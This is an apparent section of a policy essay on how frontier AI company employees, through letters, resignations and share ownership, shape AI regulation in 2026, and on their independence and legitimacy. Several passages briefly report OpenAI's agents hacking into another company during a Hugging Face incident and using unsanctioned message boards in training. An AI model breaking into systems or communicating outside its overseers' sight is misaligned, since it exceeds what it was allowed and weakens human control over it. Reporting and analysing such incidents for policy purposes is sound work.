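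Trahan's additions on self-improvement are the most plausible example of staff influencing a bill's text. They came after the letter and address its main concern. But Amodei had been making the same argument since September, and Lau and colleagues do not say who persuaded Trahan. The additions would also require companies only to disclose how far AI is building AI, and would not create a way to slow it.

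State politicians picked up the employees' language sooner. On 4 September, before Coxon resigned and Amodei's essay appeared, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier". The appeal, which has no legal force, urged all frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Its wording is close enough to the employees' letter that the letter is a likely source.

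No binding measure has yet given governments what the employees requested. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had no consensus at the start of December on what a federal law should contain. The House and Senate elected in November, both with Democratic majorities, will take up the subject in 2027 under a president who prefers self-policing.

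### Four possible causes

At least four things could explain the changes between July and December.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Amodei and several members of Congress give it as a reason | Both companies had asked for a way to slow AI in June, before the attack | Bills on containing and shutting down AI systems |
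| Public opinion | In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast | Congress passed no law on frontier safety before the election | Democrats' plans for the new Congress |
| Company interest | Common rules would also bind competitors, and both companies were planning share listings | OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay had costs | The preference for voluntary or industry-wide limits |
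| Staff pressure | A mass letter, public resignations and direct appeals to executives | The companies' June proposals came before the letter | The timing of the September statements and the word "pacing" |

Politicians cite the incident most readily. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, referred to it when she introduced the bill, in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler gave it as a reason for their bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. The accord also includes a request that companies stop their models from hacking other systems. These politicians did not need a letter from employees to know that hacking was a problem.

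Public opinion is harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of these voters were surely thinking of their electricity bills rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

AI companies may have self-interested reasons to support regulation. Critics suspect the large companies of wanting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. A company that expects to slow down anyway would also want its rivals to have to slow down. Amodei asked for antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, which would benefit them whatever their motives. However, Anthropic's proposed law would let outsiders block the company's own models, which is hard to explain as self-interest just before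 and just after it sells shares to the public.

These causes also affected one another. OpenAI's safety staff helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, which gave Amodei one of his two reasons. Coxon's thread reached tens of millions of people, so it may have influenced the polls. Companies also have an interest in keeping staff. Amodei writes that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

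This is the most specific account of how employees' preferences change company policy, though it comes from a chief executive whose strategy depends on it being true. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, other companies would overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

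Comparing companies offers slight evidence that staff pressure works. Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators. But Amodei signed the letter too, and he had spent years recruiting people who share his worries, so the same beliefs could explain both the signatures and the policy.

Researchers can separate the effect of staff pressure from that of company interest only when staff and managers want different things from the government. OpenAI's staff and managers mostly wanted the same thing in July 2026. They had earlier disagreed over SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as the company wanted.

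## Whether employees are independent and legitimate enough to share in governance

When staff and managers ask a government for the same thing, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, officials have to decide whether the staff's support tells them anything extra. The case for giving employees a recognised role in governing AI rests on five premises:

1. Staff see dangers before outsiders do.
2. They understand what they see.
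3. They can act on it.
4. Their judgement is independent enough of their employer.
5. Their aims are acceptable to the public.

How independent and legitimate employees need to be depends on their role in governance. An employee who testifies about a failed safety test doesn't need to represent anyone, because other people can check the records and decide what to do. Employees with the power to stop a release would be deciding for everyone, so their independence and aims would matter far more.

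### What staff know and can do

Staff see unreleased models first, but outsiders may be the first to notice how criminals use released ones. Cybersecurity researchers reported that someone had used Claude to steal Mexican government data, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The first premise is therefore strong for dangers that arise in training and testing, and weaker for harm after release.

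Staff at AI companies may see a danger without understanding it. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on war or labour markets, and company researchers disagree widely even about the chance of catastrophe. But an employee doesn't have to forecast anything to report how a company behaves. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned around the time the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. He thinks AI companies are too careless even about ordinary risks, and that new rules will fail without a safety culture. Few outsiders could match his first-hand knowledge of that culture.

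Employees' leverage over a company does not depend on how strong their evidence is. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to quit and Microsoft had offered them jobs, whereas three safety researchers with a well-founded worry may have no leverage. Lawmakers can partly fix this by giving employees a protected way to report concerns, which works even for people the company could easily replace.

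### Shares, salaries and shared beliefs

Employees who own shares lose money if their company slows down and its value falls. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had filed to go public by June, according to thezvi's *AI #172*. OpenAI's earlier restructuring had passed almost three-quarters of the nonprofit's control to investors and employees (Fortune, 2026), so its staff are also among its owners.

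How much owning shares biases an employee depends on the employee's influence. In a hypothetical case, an engineer holds $4 million in shares, and a pause in development would cut the share price by 15 per cent, costing the engineer $600,000. If one more signature on a letter raises the chance of a pause by one in 100,000, the expected cost of signing is $6. A chief scientist with $500 million in shares, whose support raises the chance by one in 100, faces an expected cost of $750,000. Shares therefore give the most influential people a strong reason not to support a pause, but give ordinary staff little reason not to sign a mass letter.

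People don't usually make this calculation. Someone whose savings depend on a company may find its arguments more convincing even when the expected cost is small.

Some insiders have acknowledged the pressure. Geoffrey Hinton held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google, according to Fortune (2023). Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI developers carry on despite the risk because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies (TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026)). He wrote this while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the shares did not stop him from speaking, though nobody can count the colleagues who kept quiet because of them.

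Money may not be the main thing tying employees to their companies. In an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose followers expect superhuman AI to bring either utopia or extinction. Torres, who spent ten years in this movement and now criticises it, thinks profit explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist. If Torres is right, many researchers agreed with their employer about the importance of building AI before they were hired, and selling their shares would not make them more independent. But these beliefs don't make staff obedient, since they have also led people to quit and denounce the companies.

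### The companies' part in Pacing the Frontier

Some of the people who signed the July statement from "employees of frontier AI companies" run those companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, according to thezvi. Jakub Pachocki wrote OpenAI's June proposal for an international body with Sam Altman, Gizmodo reported, and seven weeks later, as an employee, he asked for much the same thing.

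Altman's remark that OpenAI helped shape the statement's language, reported by Axios, could mean that OpenAI employees helped draft it, as one would expect with a staff letter, or that managers asked for changes before the company would endorse it. Altman did not say which words he meant. If managers did ask for changes, that could help explain why the signers demanded nothing of their own employers, though the organisers' wish for many signatures could explain it too. thezvi thinks people fight behind the scenes over phrases such as "To realize AI's potential" in letters like this one.

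OpenAI probably did not control the whole project. Encode AI, one of the nonprofits that helped organise it, had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation the year before. The text also had to satisfy people at several rival companies.

Signatures from employees of companies that had not endorsed the statement are better evidence of independent judgement. In the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 22 per cent of the signers worked for two such companies, Google and Meta. Some of the anonymous signers presumably saw a risk in using their names. Other employees went further than their employer needed them to. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who is paid to find big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder to find.

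Officials should treat Pacing the Frontier as a joint position of many staff and some managers unless they know who wrote the drafts and what changes the companies requested. A government that receives the next such letter could ask the organisers for both details.

### Whether calls for limits protect incumbents

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, big companies frighten officials into passing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that he thinks Clark and Amodei believe what they say.

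AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that other sceptics think the warnings are a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Jacob Coxon denied this when he resigned, saying that many executives express fears in private that they tone down in the press.

Sincerity is a good defence against a charge of lying but not of capture, because employees can sincerely support a rule that also makes their employer richer. Examining what the rule would do is more useful. Suppose a company has 30 per cent of a market worth $100 billion, and a safety rule shrinks the market to $90 billion. If small competitors drop out and the company's share rises to 35 per cent, its sales grow from $30 billion to $31.5 billion. If its share rises only to 32 per cent, its sales fall to $28.8 billion. The rule increases the company's sales only if its share ends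 up above a third.

Rules differ a lot in which companies they favour. A costly licence for every developer would favour the largest companies. A limit on how capable any model may be would hurt the leaders most, because everyone else could catch up. California's SB 53 exempts small competitors from its heaviest duties. Pacing the Frontier does not specify which of these kinds of rule its signers want, so it is too early to say which companies their request would favour.

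Defenders reply that the employees are asking for limits on their own companies. This is convincing for SB 1047, which OpenAI employees supported against their employer's wishes. It is less convincing for pacing, because OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for similar measures first. Anthropic has also asked for things that would plainly help its business. According to Willison, Amodei called in July 2026 for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. He cited the danger of powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments, a danger that may be real even if the crackdown would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

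### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic's independence from commercial pressure. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

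In 2023, the same nonprofit organised a one-sentence warning about extinction, which Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed. This time it had at least 80 prominent supporters on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 six days later, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

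The charge about pledges is largely right. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors went on. The new policy promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals, but it binds the company much less than the old one (Fortune, 2026). "Quietly" is unfair, though, because Anthropic announced the change and Kaplan defended it.

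There is also good evidence that Anthropic is racing. In its share prospectus, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give the company an advantage over competitors. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the signers, contrasted this with public warnings about extinction by Anthropic's leaders. But Anthropic says it delayed its next model.

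Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. It supported SB 53, which applies to its own models, but that autumn it circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws on AI. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics that Congress should override state law only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to make clearer that states could still regulate areas such as independent evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. This did not satisfy thezvi, who wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the proposed standard was nowhere near strong enough.

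Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the November statement, but Amodei had answered similar charges a few weeks earlier. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's safety message, such as its heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering dangerous biology very strictly, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and resisting the Pentagon. He said a critic could find an ulterior motive for every one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the losses were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these decisions.

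In September a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Even if true, this doesn't answer the November charge, because the safest company in a dangerous industry can still be unsafe. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) points out that the signers were judging Anthropic's conduct and had not tested its models.

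Two senior Anthropic employees, Marks and Evan Hubinger, had already conceded much of the case in September, when they publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He and the November signers therefore mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether it is right to build the technology anyway. The September statements are encouraging for a government that wants candid information, since they confirmed facts that embarrassed Anthropic. But both employees stayed, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that staff will stop a company.

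The critics have interests too. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models. Guillaume Verdon wants AI to advance faster, while some of the other signatories are activists for a pause. Most of the roughly 90 people named on the website have no obvious stake, but many are experts in other fields, such as pure mathematics or moral philosophy. None of them lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. They are freer than Anthropic's employees to criticise the company, but they know less about what happens inside it.

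One charge is that if Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts researchers worried about safety, their presence strengthens that reputation whether or not they have any influence there. An employee can test whether safety staff have influence by asking which decisions the company has changed because they objected.

### Whom employees speak for

AI companies chose their employees for their skill at building or selling AI, and nobody elected those employees. Only a small minority of them signed even the most popular statement. Employees who are sincere and independent can still want things that the public doesn't.

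In 2024 several contributors to a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power criticised the safety movement on these grounds. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, the habits by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where they presented the work. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching people who make decisions about AI.

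Ahmed told Hendrix that the community was tight-knit and gained influence when large donors arrived. For instance, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a term of teaching. Some regarded this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what beliefs lay behind it. Ahmed complained that outsiders now criticise the community more but that it is still accountable to nobody. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the issue, said that nonprofits from this movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views this crowds out.

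Cross predicted that experts would have more influence when they share training, meet often and trust one another. Ahmed considers nearly the same qualities a problem, because a group that trains, funds and reviews its own members may never hear a serious objection. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of this criticism, arguing that safety researchers escaped the drawbacks of academia by building their own institutions but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

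This research explains how a set of beliefs spread, not whether they are true. Climate scientists also recruit students and apply to sympathetic funders. Some of the evidence now comes from events instead of forums, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

The criticism is stronger when it concerns which risks get attention. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's safety policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots. The civil society group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence dominates the debate, because existing models already need governing. Officials who hear mainly from frontier company staff will hear mainly about the dangers those staff work on. Robinson's resignation shows that insiders have other worries too, but complaints like his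 get less attention than forecasts of extinction.

Staff and the public seem to agree on the narrow question of pace, since most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Jason Wolfe, one of the signers who want the public to decide, wrote that "democratic decisions are impossible" if people and policymakers lack the necessary information. This supports the premise about acceptable aims as long as staff are asking for disclosure and the means to slow down. It does not give them authority over later decisions, such as how much economic growth to give up for safety or whether to build superintelligence at all.

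### Data labellers and other contract workers

"Employee voice" usually means the voice of well-paid staff with shares. The people who label training data and rate models' answers mostly work for contractors. Ahmed, recalling a lecture by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, told Hendrix that these workers earn very little and have to view disturbing material. Some of them still believe in the industry's promises, though they may never share in the benefits.

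Raters and content moderators know things that research scientists may not. A rater reads the instructions about which answers to reward and can tell whether the deadlines leave time to follow them. Someone who filters violent or abusive material sees what a company's automatic filters miss. These workers are also less likely to have a fortune tied to the share price. But they can lose their jobs much more easily than senior researchers, so in practice they may be less free to speak.

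Pacing the Frontier and SB 53 leave out most contract workers, though the European Union's whistleblower rules cover them. Organisers included contract workers in the 2018 Google walkout.

Data labellers can't judge whether a new model might escape control, but neither can most of a company's recruiters and lawyers, some of whom signed the July statement. A government that wants to consult "the workforce" on how companies treat data and the people who handle it should include those people. For a judgement on a model's ability to hack, it should ask the few people who tested the model, whatever type of contract they have.

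### Military and economic decisions

The democratic objection is strongest in military policy. If engineers in London or San Francisco decide which lawful operations their country may carry out, voters cannot remove them as they could remove a government that used AI badly in war. An employee's conscience is also an unreliable safeguard, because later staff might use the same power to support something most people oppose.

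Refusing to help is different from deciding for others. An engineer who won't work on targeting software leaves the government free to hire someone else, and the Pentagon did find other suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms. Democracies usually allow people to refuse such work by changing jobs. The objection to staff influence is stronger when the staff are harder to replace. If only one company could supply a system that a country needed for its defence, a staff veto there would amount to control over public policy.

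Slowing AI down would also affect people who had no say. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares. A sudden pause could therefore shrink the pensions of people who have never heard of Pacing the Frontier. A company's managers don't consult these people either when they expose them to the risks of going fast. Neither employees nor managers have a mandate, so leaving the decision with managers does not make it democratic.

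Some people regard staff as a supplement to public oversight, which is still weak. As long as companies mostly police themselves, an employee who objects may be one of the few checks on them. But this check is uneven because it depends on who happens to work there and how much they are willing to risk. It could also do harm if politicians treated responsible staff as a reason not to create a regulator. The role of staff is easiest to justify when they bring evidence to a body that voters can hold to account and leave the decision to it.

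### Experts outside the companies

Governments have other experts to consult. The best-known group writes the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, leads the more than 100 experts who work on it, and governments nominate an advisory panel. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #154*, called the 2026 edition "a respectable report for respectable people". This was faint praise, since thezvi wants more urgency, but it fairly describes the purpose of such a panel.

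The authors have a better claim to legitimacy than company staff, because many governments helped choose their advisers. They also don't need any one AI company's approval to publish. But they depend mainly on published research, so they learn of dangers late. The 2026 edition came out in February, three months before OpenAI's agents began to use unsanctioned message boards in training. University researchers have lost access too. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips.

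| Group | Access to unreleased models | Independence from the company | Claim to speak for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company staff | Direct, but varies by job | Low: salary, shares and secrecy agreements | None |
| Embedded assessors, such as METR | Within terms agreed with the company | Medium: the company can restrict access and redact | None, unless a regulator appoints them |
| Government institutes | Some, often by agreement with the company | High, but ministers set their priorities | Indirect, through elected governments |
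| International AI Safety Report authors | Little | High for most, though some may have links to industry | Indirect, through the governments that nominate advisers |
| University and civil society critics | Little | Varies with their funding | Limited to the groups they work with |

The ratings are rough, and people move between the rows. Geoffrey Irving, who went from DeepMind to the British government's institute, signed the statement against Anthropic as a co-founder of another organisation. Careers like his give outside experts useful knowledge of the companies, but they also mean that many of these experts learned the subject from the same colleagues as the staff whose claims they check.

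Outsiders' funding can also come from the industry. Hiscott and Hendrycks argue that Anthropic's leaders fund nearly all AI safety work and that this discourages outside critics. "Nearly all" seems exaggerated, since governments fund their own institutes. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so their donations could become very large after the listing. The pledge gives the founders less personal reason to put profit first, but it also gives every safety group hoping for a grant a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise. Critics see the same conflict of interest in Anthropic's employees.
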